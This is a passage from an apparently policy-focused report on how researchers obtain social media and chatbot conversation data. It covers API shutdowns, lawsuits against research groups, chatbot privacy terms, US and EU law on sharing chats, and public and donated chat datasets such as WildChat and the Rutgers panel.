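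A dispute in 2024 showed how such knowledge can affect a result. Researchers led by a team at the University of Massachusetts Amherst pointed out in *Science* that Meta had made emergency changes to its feed algorithm around the election, during the experiment. They estimated that the changes had cut the share of misinformation in users' feeds by at least 24%. The comparison group, which kept the algorithmic feed, was therefore using a version with unusually little misinformation. The experiment may still have correctly measured how that version differed from a chronological feed, but it could not show what the ordinary algorithm did, as many readers thought it had.

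The academics on the study defended their findings, and *Science* did not retract the paper. Meta had publicly announced that it was taking emergency measures. But a reader of the paper could not have worked out how much the measures changed the feed, and the critics' estimate came four years after the election.

### Paid access and the end of CrowdTangle

All these arrangements involved a few selected teams. Most researchers relied on the ordinary APIs, and within eighteen months three of the most widely used sources closed or began to charge.

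Twitter, which Elon Musk had bought in October 2022 and later renamed X, ended free API access in February 2023. Since 2021, a Twitter program had let academics collect up to 10 million posts a month for free. After the change, they could pay $5,000 a month for 1 million posts. Burnat and Davidson list Botometer, a tool that estimated whether an account was automated, among the projects that ended as a result.

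Reddit began charging heavy users of its API in July 2023, and more than 8,500 of its forums closed temporarily in protest. AI developers had been training language models on Reddit posts, and Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, had said he did not want to give the site's data to the largest technology companies for free. Reddit later sold access to Google and OpenAI. Researchers who had no part in these sales lost Pushshift, an independent archive that many of them had used to get old posts.

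Meta closed CrowdTangle in August 2024. The tool had shown journalists, fact-checkers and academics which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram, often to the company's embarrassment. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, has some better data, including view counts for posts, which CrowdTangle never showed. But users must apply through a data archive at the University of Michigan and belong to an academic or nonprofit research institution, a condition that excludes most newsrooms.

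Burnat and Davidson compared what four companies had offered in the past with what they offered academics at the end of 2024.

| Company | Earlier access | Access for academics at the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| X | up to 10 million posts a month on the academic program | $100 a month for 10,000 posts, $5,000 a month for 1 million |
| Reddit | unlimited | free up to 100 requests a minute; otherwise $0.24 per 1,000 requests |
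| TikTok | none | a research API for selected projects |
| Meta | 200 requests an hour | free for approved applicants |

By one estimate, Reddit's API would cost a typical research project about $12,000 a year, assuming 50 million requests. That probably overstates the burden, because a program using the free allowance around the clock could make about 52 million requests a year. The loss of Pushshift mattered more, because Reddit's own API returns only about the latest thousand posts in any listing, however many requests a researcher makes.

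The audit's most important finding is that all four companies gave commercial partners more access to data than they gave researchers. X sold complete streams of posts to businesses, and Reddit supplied data to OpenAI. Burnat and Davidson conclude that privacy was mostly a pretext for the restrictions. The audit notes that universities also sign data agreements, which weakens the possible defense that business partners can be sued for breaking their contracts. Their conclusion is convincing for X and Reddit, since most of the posts were public and both companies openly wanted to be paid. It is less convincing for Facebook's 2018 restrictions, because the company's loose rules on apps had just exposed the data of tens of millions of people.

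Burnat and Davidson also argue that platforms restrict access as they deploy more AI, and they pair each restriction with an AI launch from about the same time. This part of the audit is weaker because large platforms launch AI features so often that almost any restriction will fall close to one. Burnat and Davidson also place the launch of X's chatbot, Grok, within three months of the end of X's free API, but X released Grok in November 2023, nine months after the API change.

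Outsiders could not get some information at any price, including how far an algorithm had boosted a given post. Burnat and Davidson connect this gap with Instagram's effect on teenagers. Instagram's own researchers had found that the app made body image worse for one in three teenage girls who already had body image concerns, and the public learned of this in 2021 only because a whistleblower leaked the documents. Better API access might not have revealed that finding, since the researchers had obtained it by asking teenagers, but it would have let outsiders examine what the app was showing teenagers.

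Europe's Digital Services Act now gives researchers a legal right to some platform data. In the United States, researchers who could not pay for access or did not qualify for it had to rely on scraping, which uses software to copy what a website displays.

### Lawsuits against research groups

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, poses little threat to researchers who scrape pages that anyone can view. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, explains that courts have confined the act to real intrusions into computer systems, and that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, refused in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* to apply it to scraping public data. Platforms can still sue for breach of contract, because their terms of service usually ban scraping.

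In July 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning nonprofit that had scraped posts for reports accusing the platform of tolerating hate speech. X claimed that the reports had driven away advertisers and cost it tens of millions of dollars. In March 2024, Charles Breyer, a federal judge in California, dismissed the case. He wrote that X had sued "to punish CCDH for CCDH publications that criticized X Corp." (Fortune, 2024). X's alleged losses came from the reports, and the scraping itself had done little measurable harm. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University had urged the court not to let companies use contract claims to recover damages for harm to their reputation.

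X appealed. Nayar, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that filed a brief supporting CCDH, called the suit an attempt to stifle criticism. The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal in autumn 2026. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*, one judge questioned X's claim for contract damages and another doubted that the defendants could be liable for publishing true information. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

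Commercial scrapers have also won in court. A California judge dismissed X's complaint against Bright Data, an Israeli company that sells scraped posts (MediaPost, *Judge Throws Out X's Claims Against Data Scraper*). Bright Data had defeated a similar suit by Meta a few months earlier.

X has had more success against Media Matters, a left-leaning media watchdog. In November 2023 the group published screenshots of major companies' ads beside pro-Nazi posts. X sued in Texas, alleging that Media Matters had manufactured the pairings by following extremist accounts and refreshing the page until the ads appeared. The dispute is about how the group ran a test account, so the court decisions that protect scraping do not help Media Matters. Judge Reed O'Connor let the case proceed in 2024. Techdirt's *Elon Musk’s Ridiculous SLAPP Suit Gets Green Light from Partisan Judge* (2024) attacked his decision,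 arguing that the cost of defending such a suit is itself a punishment.

Media Matters has since had to fight X in several countries. In March 2025 it sued X over what it called "libel tourism" (Michigan Public, *Media Matters sues Elon Musk's X over 'libel tourism' legal assault*, 2025). It won an order blocking X's cases abroad, but the Ninth Circuit overturned the order in December 2025 because the group had waited too long to ask for it. That left X free to continue in Ireland and Singapore (Bloomberg Law, *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters*, 2025). By then Media Matters said it had spent millions of dollars. In April 2026 O'Connor's court ordered it to give X its employee lists and information about its editorial process (Brewer, *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists*, 2026).

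Individuals, as well as platforms, have sued researchers. A health activist and the founder of a right-wing website sued researchers who had tracked false claims about the 2020 election, accusing them of helping to censor social media posts. DiResta (2026), one of the defendants, recounts in *Happy Thanksgiving! We beat Stephen Miller in court* that a federal court in Louisiana dismissed the case in 2026 and an appeals court affirmed the dismissal in November. She notes that getting the dismissal took three years. The Stanford Internet Observatory, where she had worked, had lost most of its staff and much of its program long before the researchers won.

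A small organization therefore has to consider whether it could pay for a lawsuit even if it won. Researchers who study AI report similar pressure. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *State of Independent Technology Research 2026* (2026) describes large AI companies sending aggressive subpoenas to small nonprofits. In its survey, 72% of independent AI researchers named developers' lack of transparency as a major barrier. The coalition surveyed its own members, who may have met more obstacles than other researchers.

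### Why chats are harder to study than posts

Social media researchers who lost API access could often keep working in some form, because many posts remained visible to anyone. CCDH scraped them, and Media Matters opened an account to view them. An outsider can open a chatbot account too, but it shows only how the chatbot answers that outsider. Nobody can scrape other people's conversations, except the few that users make public. Getting the rest without permission would mean breaking into accounts or company servers, which the anti-hacking law still covers.

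Public posts also let outsiders check a company's figures. If X disputes a count of hateful posts, a reader can look up the posts. Giglietto caught Facebook's error by comparing two of the company's own publications. When a chatbot company reports how often its users mention suicide, no outsider can inspect the records behind the figure.

The privacy objection is also stronger for chats. Someone who posts on X generally expects strangers to read it, whereas chats are more like the searches that AOL released and usually reveal more. Social Science One's solution is hard to apply to chats. Facebook could add noise to a count of clicks, but there is no comparable way to add noise to a conversation that a researcher needs to read.

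Researchers can also use the Ad Observatory's method to study chats, since users can donate their own. Facebook's complaint about third parties would be stronger here than it was for the copied ads, because users' chats describe relatives and friends who, unlike advertisers, have not chosen to address the public.

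## What chatbot companies may do with chats, and whom they may show them to

Chatbot companies can study chats without an API, a scraper or volunteers, because they hold the logs and users have accepted their terms. They are not entirely free to do so, since privacy law and business contracts limit some uses. Giving chats to outsiders is legally riskier than reading them, because a 1986 US law that probably covers chatbots lets a provider look at the messages it stores but restricts whom it can share them with.

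### What users agree to

Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford University read 28 privacy documents from six US developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six train their models on users' chats by default, according to Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025). Some keep chats indefinitely, and only some say they remove personal information before training. The four companies with many other products routinely combine chats with data such as searches and purchases.

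In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, the French law professor Christakis (2026) compared the policies, settings screens and help pages of five consumer services as they stood on February 23, 2026.

| Service | Training on chats by default | What opting out involves | How long the company may keep chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | yes | a setting; chat history stays | about 30 days for temporary chats; no separate period stated for chats that staff review |
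| Gemini | yes, while "Keep Activity" is on | turning that setting off, which also stops Gemini from saving chat history | up to 3 years for reviewed chats, even if the user deletes them |
| Claude | yes, since September 2025 | a setting; no stated loss of features | 5 years in back-end systems with training on, 30 days with it off; up to 2 years for flagged chats |
| Grok | yes | a setting; Grok still works | about 30 days for private chats, with exceptions |
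| DeepSeek | policy allows training; default unclear | a right to opt out, with no clear path | no clear period for reviewed chats |

If a ChatGPT or Grok user who has opted out of training clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on a reply, the whole conversation becomes available for training. X's terms, revised in January 2026, also give the company a license to use prompts and replies "for any purpose", which seems to weaken the opt-out it offers for Grok.

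Opting out of training also doesn't stop a company from studying the chats. Christakis found that providers use the word "improve" for several activities, including training, building safety filters and analyzing how people use the product. Most reserve the right to use chats for safety even when a user has turned training off. Anthropic states in its help pages that it may still use chats flagged by its safety software to "advance our safety research". Anthropic's staff can therefore study a flagged chat about self-harm even if the user opted out of training.

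The privacy policies of OpenAI and Anthropic also list research among the purposes for which they use personal data. Facebook's policy did not include the word "research" at the time of its mood experiment, so a chatbot company that publishes a study of its users' chats today can more credibly say that it told them. But few users are likely to have read these policies. Christakis cites a British study in which 76% of chatbot users lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks, and a 2024 Consumer Reports survey in which 45% of US adults thought chatbot companies should never store health information.

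### The people who read them

All five services reserve the right to have people read chats, but only Google warns users prominently. On its Gemini privacy page, Google asks users not to enter anything they "wouldn't want a reviewer to see".

In 2026 the news site 404 Media reported that OpenAI was paying hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies, under the codename Project Lily. According to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026), the contractors do not see usernames. They can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes reveals other things the person has used it for and where they may live. OpenAI first runs the text through a filter that removes personal information, but acknowledges on its page about the filter that it can miss uncommon identifiers. 404 Media asked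 OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. The company didn't answer until after publication, when it pointed to a help page.

Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human reviewers, for users who have the relevant setting on, and said it removes account identifiers first.

These contractors read partly de-identified chats and judge whether the chatbot answered well, which is much of what an outside safety researcher would like to do. The Common Rule doesn't apply to them, and they differ legally from that researcher in that they work for OpenAI, on a task OpenAI has chosen.

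### Limits on a company's own use

The strictest limits come from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies to any company that offers its service to people in the EU. The company needs one of six legal bases for each purpose for which it uses personal data. To answer a user's question, it can usually rely on its contract with the user. For training and analysis, companies commonly rely on "legitimate interests". They must need the data for a lawful aim, and the user's interests must not outweigh that aim. Users can object to processing on this basis. Data about religion, sex life or health, including chats about self-harm, needs a further justification, such as explicit consent.

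The company must also state its purposes when it collects the chats, and it can't later use them for an incompatible purpose. It may keep identifiable chats only as long as those purposes require. Christakis notes that keeping chats for a very long time therefore raises a legal problem even if the company never trains on them. European regulators also say that a company can't escape its duties with a clause that makes users responsible for what they type.

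Enforcement has been modest. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, including €9 million for processing data without an adequate legal basis, and OpenAI said it would appeal. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that when a company collects people's data, it must tell them who will receive it, even if the recipient could never identify them. For Project Lily, this means OpenAI can't use its filter to excuse a failure to mention contractors.

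The United States has no general federal privacy law. The FTC can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and it uses that power mainly to hold companies to their promises. In 2023 the online therapy company BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million after the FTC alleged that it had promised to keep users' health data private and then shared it with advertisers. A chatbot company whose policy openly allows staff to study chats doesn't break a promise by studying them. But the FTC warned in 2024 that it might be illegal for a company to change its policy quietly and apply the new version to old chats. When Anthropic began training on consumer chats in 2025, it showed existing users the training setting on a screen where they had to accept the new terms.

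State laws add further limits. California's law, which applies to all six developers in the Stanford comparison, lets people see and delete their data and stop a company from selling it. It also requires a company's use of data to be proportionate to the purposes it has disclosed. Washington State requires consent for collecting health data beyond what a company needs to provide the service a person asked for. That rule could restrict even a company's own study of chats about self-harm.

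Business customers negotiate tighter limits than any of these. Developers typically don't train on business customers' data unless the customer agrees, and some contracts bar the developer from keeping prompts once the model has replied. If a companion app runs on OpenAI's model under such a contract, OpenAI has no stored chats from the app to study for evidence of harm to its users.

A company can also design a chatbot so that the company itself can't read the chats. In May 2026 Meta launched a WhatsApp mode that runs conversations with its chatbot on hardware Meta can't see into. Christakis (2026), in the second part of *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, welcomed this but pointed out that a provider can't step in to prevent harm in a conversation it can't see. Nobody inside or outside Meta can study those chats unless users hand them over.

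For ordinary consumer chats, US law mostly requires a company to disclose what it does with them and to follow what it disclosed. European law requires the company to justify each use, and an internal study of sensitive chats could fail to meet that requirement.

### Europe's easier terms for research

The GDPR relaxes several of its rules for scientific research if the researcher protects the data, for example by replacing names with codes. Research counts as compatible with a company's original purpose for collecting the data, so researchers can reuse old chats for a study that nobody had planned when users wrote them. They can also keep the data longer. EU or national law can permit them to use health data without explicit consent, though the conditions vary by country.

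These terms depend on the work's purpose and don't require a university. According to the regulation's preamble, "scientific research" should be read broadly, to include technological development and privately funded work. A chatbot company can therefore claim the same treatment as a professor if it's really doing science. People disagree about how much company work qualifies. In 2020 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, argued that research should follow recognized methods and ethical standards and aim to add to society's knowledge rather than mainly serve private interests. A published study of loneliness among users might pass that test, but a dashboard showing why people cancel their subscriptions would not. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a definition under which research that also serves a commercial interest could still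 count as scientific.

The professor has more leeway than the company on informing users. A company that collects chats directly from users must tell them what it will do with the data, and the GDPR contains no research exception to that duty. Someone who gets the chats from the company doesn't have to notify every user if doing so would take disproportionate effort. *EDPS v SRB* may also help her. The court also accepted that coded data may not count as personal data for a recipient who has no realistic means of identifying anyone, though that condition is hard to meet with free text.

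These provisions make it easier for a willing company to give European chats to a researcher, but they don't require any company to share. One that doesn't want to can still cite the GDPR as its reason for refusing.

### Reading chats versus handing them over

California's privacy law doesn't greatly restrict sharing either. It doesn't apply to nonprofit universities, and it lets a company pass on de-identified data if the recipient promises by contract not to re-identify anyone. The more serious US obstacle is the Stored Communications Act, which Congress passed in 1986 to protect email and other messages held by service providers.

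The Act makes it a crime to break into stored messages but exempts the provider, so the provider may read what it stores. The Act also forbids a provider that serves the public to "divulge to any person or entity the contents" of users' communications. The exceptions include consent from the sender or recipient, disclosure needed to run or protect the service, and emergencies involving a risk of death or serious injury. There is no exception for research. A provider may give records that don't reveal content, such as the time of a message, to anyone other than the government.

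Suppose a company sends the professor a file of 10,000 chats about self-harm, each from a different user, with the names removed. Her university may decide that the Common Rule doesn't cover the study. But the Act has no exception for de-identified text, so if it covers chatbots, the company may have broken it. Each user who is entitled to damages can claim at least $1,000, so the whole file could expose the company to at least $10 million in damages. Some courts require proof of actual loss for any award, but a cautious company lawyer would still consider the risk. If the company instead hires contractors to read the file, it can argue that they act on its behalf or that it needs them to run the service. It could hire the professor as a contractor too, but she would no longer be independent.

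Whether the Act covers chatbots is unsettled. The Act applies to services that let people send or receive electronic communications and to services that store or process data for the public. Chatbots may fall outside it because their users aren't writing to another person. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that the Act protects both a user's prompts and the chatbot's replies. She writes that courts have for more than 20 years treated exchanges between a browser and a website as electronic communications, although only a computer is on the other end, and have also treated search queries as the contents of communications. Pell and Salgado (2026), in *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*, reach a similar conclusion from the law's history, arguing that Congress meant to protect people who upload data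 for their own use, even when there is no second person.

The government seems to agree. In 2025, a Homeland Security Investigations agent cited the Act when seeking a warrant for a ChatGPT user's records, though Pfefferkorn admits that the agent may have copied the wording from a template for email. Lawyers on a panel at a 2026 privacy conference thought that the Act probably covers many chatbots but that its dated definitions could lead a court to disagree, according to Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*.

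The main argument against applying the Act to chatbot companies comes from a murder case. Adrian Pina, charged with killing his brother, wanted the brother's social media messages from Snap and Meta for his defense. In 2024 a California appeals court held that the Act didn't protect the messages, because the companies' ability to access and use customers' data for their own business "takes them outside the strictures of the Act". Chatbot companies that train on chats use customers' data at least as extensively, so the same reasoning would seem to put them outside the Act too.

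Civil liberties and business groups both opposed that ruling. The Electronic Frontier Foundation told the California Supreme Court that the Act has always restricted disclosure to third parties even though providers can see the messages, as Nayar explained. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce filed a brief making a similar point, and its *Snap Inc. v. Superior Court of San Diego County* (2025) still listed the case as pending in July 2026. The text of the Act supports their view, since it plainly assumes that providers have access to what they store. If the appeals court's view prevailed and spread to chatbots, companies could share chats with researchers without fear of violating the Act. But companies could also share chats for worse reasons, and private litigants could subpoena chats.

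The consent exception may matter more to researchers than the outcome of that case. Unlike an email, a chat involves only one person, and that person's consent is enough. A company could ask for it on the settings page where it already asks about training. It could also include research sharing in its general terms, although courts might not accept that as consent to something so specific. Companies therefore have a real reason under the Act not to send researchers chats without asking users, but they seldom ask, and the Act doesn't explain why.

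### Who receives chats anyway

Many outside firms already handle chats. In *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, Christakis describes how the five providers compared share user data with cloud hosts, analytics services, review contractors, makers of safety tools and customer support firms, though all five promise in some form not to sell it. Under the GDPR, these firms are usually "processors", which may use the data only as the chatbot company instructs. Some of the sharing protects users, for example when a vendor looks for abuse. Users typically can't find out which firms see readable text, or for how long.

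Courts can force a company to disclose chats to its opponents in a lawsuit. The New York Times and other publishers, which are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, wanted ChatGPT logs to see how often the chatbot reproduced their articles. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve its logs. According to *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* (Suarez and Mieczkowski, 2026), the order covered chats that users had deleted or marked as temporary. The court later scaled back the order, but the plaintiffs could still seek the logs OpenAI had already saved.

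OpenAI resisted handing over the logs, citing users' privacy and the burden of producing them, and offered to search for relevant conversations itself. Wang ordered it to produce a whole sample of 20 million. She relied on the sample being a small part of the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held, on OpenAI removing identifying details first, and on a protective order limiting who could see the material and what they could do with it. Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on January 5, 2026. According to an opinion piece in Common Dreams, he considered users' privacy interests weaker than those of people whose calls had been wiretapped, because users had voluntarily given their words to a company that kept them in the ordinary course of business. Within three months of the original order, the plaintiffs were asking for 108 million conversations.

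In February 2026 Jed Rakoff, another judge in the same court, drew a similar conclusion from a chatbot's terms. A criminal defendant had argued that his conversations with Claude were confidential. According to the law firm O'Melveny, Rakoff replied that Anthropic's privacy policy had put the defendant on notice that the company reserved the right to disclose data to third parties. The terms that let a company study chats can therefore weaken a user's case for keeping them from others. That June the Supreme Court was more protective of privacy in *Chatrie v. United States*. It held that people who let Google store their location don't give up their privacy against the police "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". That case concerned government searches, so it doesn't overturn Stein's ruling in a civil suit.

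The log order is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the Stored Communications Act covers ChatGPT, because the Act has no exception for civil lawsuits. It weakens any argument that no outsider could safely handle millions of chats. OpenAI had to de-identify a sample under court supervision, and similar technical protections could be used for research. The protective order is harder to copy because a judge can punish lawyers who violate it. It also restricts the logs to use in the lawsuit, so the lawyers are unlikely to publish what they learn from the chats about suicide or delusion.

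*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes a "Catch-22" for people challenging an AI system in court: they must show why they need particular records, but can't do so without seeing the records. Academics working with Facebook would recognize the problem, but litigants at least have a judge who can order the company to cooperate. In July 2026, a federal judge in California ordered Anthropic to preserve more than 500 million Claude prompts and replies for a dispute over song lyrics, according to Mealey's *Anthropic Must Preserve More Than 500 Million Claude Prompts, Outputs, Judge Says* (2026). No American researcher can get such an order for a study.

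Information about chats also leaks through ordinary web tracking. For *Tracking Conversations* (2026), Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues opened new accounts on 20 popular chatbots, typed "pregnancy test near me" into each and recorded what the Chrome browser sent and to whom. Seventeen of the 20 shared information with at least one outside company. Fifteen shared the conversation's web address or identifying number, which lets the recipient link other data to the same chat but doesn't reveal its text.

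Three smaller services, Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, sent readable pieces of both the prompt and the reply to Microsoft Clarity, a tool that records what visitors see on a page so the site's owner can replay it. None of the best-known chatbots did that, although Claude put a keyword from the prompt into the page title, which then reached the company that supplies its customer support widget. Gemini and Meta AI contacted no outside companies, partly because Google and Meta run their own tracking and advertising systems. Private chat modes substantially reduced the tracking. The test used one prompt in one browser, so it can't establish how often this happens in normal use or what the recipients do with the data. Still, some services let an analytics vendor receive conversation text, probably without their users' knowledge, while a researcher who asked for the same text would have to justify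 the request to an ethics office and a legal department.

### Terms that restrict outside research

The terms of service also govern what researchers may do with the chatbots. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the rules of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI in November 2025. Most of these rules were written to stop misuse, but several also restrict legitimate studies.

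All five companies have rules against abusing the platform, and these often forbid getting around a model's safeguards. Red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, have to get around those safeguards. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the terms would prohibit such work even though independent testing is important. OpenAI bans national security uses without its approval, but Davidson and colleagues found no direct way to apply for it. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek restrict passing a chatbot off as a human, which psychologists sometimes need to do in experiments.

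Other clauses limit how researchers can use language models to study chat logs. A researcher with thousands of donated chats might want a model to sort them by mood, since reading them all would take months. Anthropic forbids using its models to infer people's emotions except for medical or safety reasons. OpenAI forbids using its models to classify individuals by their social behavior or personal traits, or to infer emotions in workplaces and schools. A study of suicidal users would probably fit Anthropic's exception, but one on loneliness or political anger might not. The companies aren't customers bound by these terms, so they can use their own models to analyze chats on a far larger scale.

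Davidson and colleagues examined only the wording of the terms. They did not interview researchers or count how often companies had enforced a clause, so the terms may deter less work than they appear to forbid. The uncertainty can still harm research, because a company can close an account in the middle of a project or change its terms before a grant runs out. Where disputes must be settled adds to the risk, since xAI's terms send them to Texas and DeepSeek's to Hangzhou. Davidson and colleagues propose a standard "Research Use" addendum that would expressly permit genuine research, including on sensitive topics, under suitable ethical oversight. It would protect a red-teamer's account and let the researcher with donated chats sort them by mood, but she would still have to find the donors herself.

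## Where outside researchers get chats instead, 2023–2026

Since 2023, researchers who could not get chats from a company have run their own free chatbots, asked users for transcripts, paid people for their chat histories and copied conversations that users had made public. Others have simulated conversations by having one AI model play the user while another replied. Some of the resulting collections contain as many conversations as the companies' own published studies, but none is a random sample of a chatbot's users.

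### Free chatbots that publish their conversations

Anyone who runs a chatbot has its logs, so outside researchers can collect chats by running one themselves. From April 2023 to April 2024, researchers from Cornell University, the Allen Institute for AI and other institutions let visitors to a public web page use OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models for free, without an account. As Zhao, Ren and colleagues explain in *WildChat* (2024), visitors had to accept an agreement about the collection, use and sharing of their data, then confirm it in a second message, before they could type anything. The researchers published the conversations as a dataset, also called WildChat.

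A group led from the University of California, Berkeley, released a similar dataset from a website where visitors could chat with 25 models or compare two of them side by side. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) relied on the site's terms of use for consent, as chatbot companies do, but these terms also allowed the researchers to release the conversations.

| | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
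|---|---|---|
| Period | April 2023 to April 2024 | April to August 2023 |
| Consent | an agreement and a second confirmation | terms of use |
| Conversations | 1,039,785 | 1,000,000 |
| IP addresses, a rough count of users | 204,736 | 210,479 |
| Models | GPT-3.5 (76%) and GPT-4 (24%) | 25, mostly the open model Vicuna |
| Share of exchanges in English | 53% | 78% |
| User messages that OpenAI's moderation software flagged | 6.05% | 3.08%, in a sample of 1,000 |

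Free, anonymous access affected who used WildChat's chatbot and what they asked for. About a quarter of users were in Russia or China, where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) examined over 500,000 English conversations and found that more than a third involved fiction, including roleplay and erotica, and that heavy users produced much of it. One user asked for the same story about a time-traveling news editor in more than 30 conversations.

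Visitors to the LMSYS site often came to test the models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes their chats as evaluation sessions in which adversarial and explicit prompts are especially common. Scripts appear to have submitted some groups of near-identical prompts in batches. Vicuna was the site's default model, and one version of it accounts for almost half of the conversations. GPT-4 accounts for 7,304.

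The professor who wants to study 10,000 chats about self-harm would not find them in these datasets. Moderation software flagged only 863 of the million LMSYS conversations for self-harm, though the true number is probably higher because the software misses some harmful content. Most of those conversations were also with models that few people use today. Only 3.7% of WildChat conversations ran past ten exchanges, so it has few of the long ones in which a user might come to depend on a chatbot.

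Ethics review is a minor obstacle for researchers who download these datasets, since the exemption for publicly available information usually applies. The privacy risk is harder to remove. Zhao and colleagues used software to strip out names, phone numbers and other identifiers in ten languages, and they replaced IP addresses with codes. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), a study of how WildChat users write stories, warns that the chats still often contain identifiable information. The study also linked chats that seemed to come from one person using several IP addresses, which makes that person easier to recognize. WildChat's creators have deleted some chats at users' request. To respect those deletions, the study releases its data in a form that other researchers must combine with the official WildChat file.

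These projects also cost money, and the WildChat team had to suspend its GPT-4 service from July to October 2023 because of its budget. Zheng and colleagues wrote that commercial developers already have vast numbers of user queries but often withhold them for competitive reasons. Anthropic's Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) partly agree, acknowledging in *Clio* that companies face competitive pressure not to release usage data, even when releasing it would serve the public, because rivals could use the data to learn about a company's users.

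### How the public datasets compare with Claude's users

The same Anthropic paper contains one of the few direct comparisons between public datasets and a company's own chats. Anthropic Insights, then called Clio, uses AI models to summarize and group conversations so that analysts see patterns rather than individual chats. Tamkin and colleagues used it to sort a million conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai by task, and also analyzed the tasks in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M.

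Coding made up 15% to 25% of conversations on Claude.ai, in WildChat and in the LMSYS chats. The other main uses differed. On Claude.ai, writing, research and education each made up 6% to 10%. WildChat contained many requests to write prompts for image generators, and the LMSYS chats contained more attempts to test what models could do and where they would refuse.

The agreement on coding is less reliable than it looks. In their own classification of a WildChat sample, which used only the first exchange of English conversations, Zhao and colleagues put coding at 6.7%. The two teams used different categories and methods, which seems to have changed the result by a factor of two or more. Outsiders can reanalyze WildChat to find out why, but only Anthropic can reanalyze the Claude.ai chats. The comparison also covers tasks rather than harms, so it doesn't show whether distressed users are as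 common in WildChat as on Claude.ai. Tamkin and colleagues add that patterns on Claude may not hold for other chatbots, whose users may be very different.

### Donated transcripts

Data donation gives researchers conversations from the commercial products themselves. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how chatbots respond to vulnerable users. They started with 553 transcripts that users of the companion chatbots Replika and Character.AI had donated to an earlier study. They removed roleplay that had no connection to the user's real identity and conversations too short to be meaningful, which left 145 transcripts from 92 people.

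A university study that recruits donors normally needs IRB review, but the selection of donors limits the results more than the paperwork does. Donors choose what to hand over, and the people a chatbot harmed most may be the least willing or able to share those conversations. The transcripts also omit settings that shape the chatbot's replies. Character.AI users can create their own characters, so a researcher who sees a cold reply to a grieving user cannot tell whether it came from the company's model or from the instructions someone wrote for that character.

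A single transcript also can't show how a chatbot's behavior changes over time. Most Replika donors contributed one conversation each, and the Character.AI donors about two. Chu and colleagues studied change in a separate experiment, in which 110 people talked once a week for four weeks to a GPT-4.1 chatbot that remembered earlier sessions. Over the four weeks, it asked distressed users fewer and fewer follow-up questions. When the distress came from within, it also set boundaries or referred users to outside help more often, and pushed back less.

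The experiment's participants came back on a schedule to a chatbot that researchers had set up with minimal instructions, so their experience may differ from that of people who turn to a companion app every night. The experiment also lasted only four weeks. The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns on technology's social effects, reports that clinicians want to follow the same anonymous users across sessions for weeks and months, ideally with measures of health or loneliness alongside the chats. Company reports don't provide this either. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) compares published studies by companies such as Anthropic and Microsoft to satellite images, which show forests and cities but not life on the streets.

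### Paid panels

Market research firms have long paid people to share shopping receipts or browsing records, and some now collect chats. MFour (2026), an American firm, announced that its panel had supplied more than a million ChatGPT conversations in 22 days that spring. It advertises the data to brands that want to know how consumers use AI.

Researchers can use such panels too. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026) analyzed chats from 2,626 Americans whom the data firm Measure Protocol had paid to share their ChatGPT or Gemini histories. The collection covered four months in 2025 and more than 1.1 million prompts. Wang and colleagues, who work for the consultancy Stripe Partners, selected about 84,000 conversations on money and health and looked for signs of confusion, such as users repeating a question. In their ethics section, they say that members opted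 in and that the data they received was de-identified, but they mention no ethics board.

The largest academic panel is Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, in which 73,852 people in the United States shared their ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026. The published figures cover 65,689 adults and 3.4 million conversations. By comparison, Anthropic and OpenAI each analyzed about a million conversations in studies that *Where can AI be used?* (2026) summarizes, and Microsoft analyzed 200,000. Google analyzed 15 million in a July 2026 report, according to Nordqvist's *What Google's new AI study tells us* (2026).

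A panel that follows people for a year can, in principle, show how one person's use changes, which single donations can't. The Rutgers panel also contains enough sensitive chats to study. Rutgers found that 22% of conversations concerned health, and that a fifth of those, about 4% of the total or roughly 150,000 conversations, involved emotional support. But Rutgers publishes only totals, so researchers elsewhere who want to read the conversations now depend on Rutgers for access.

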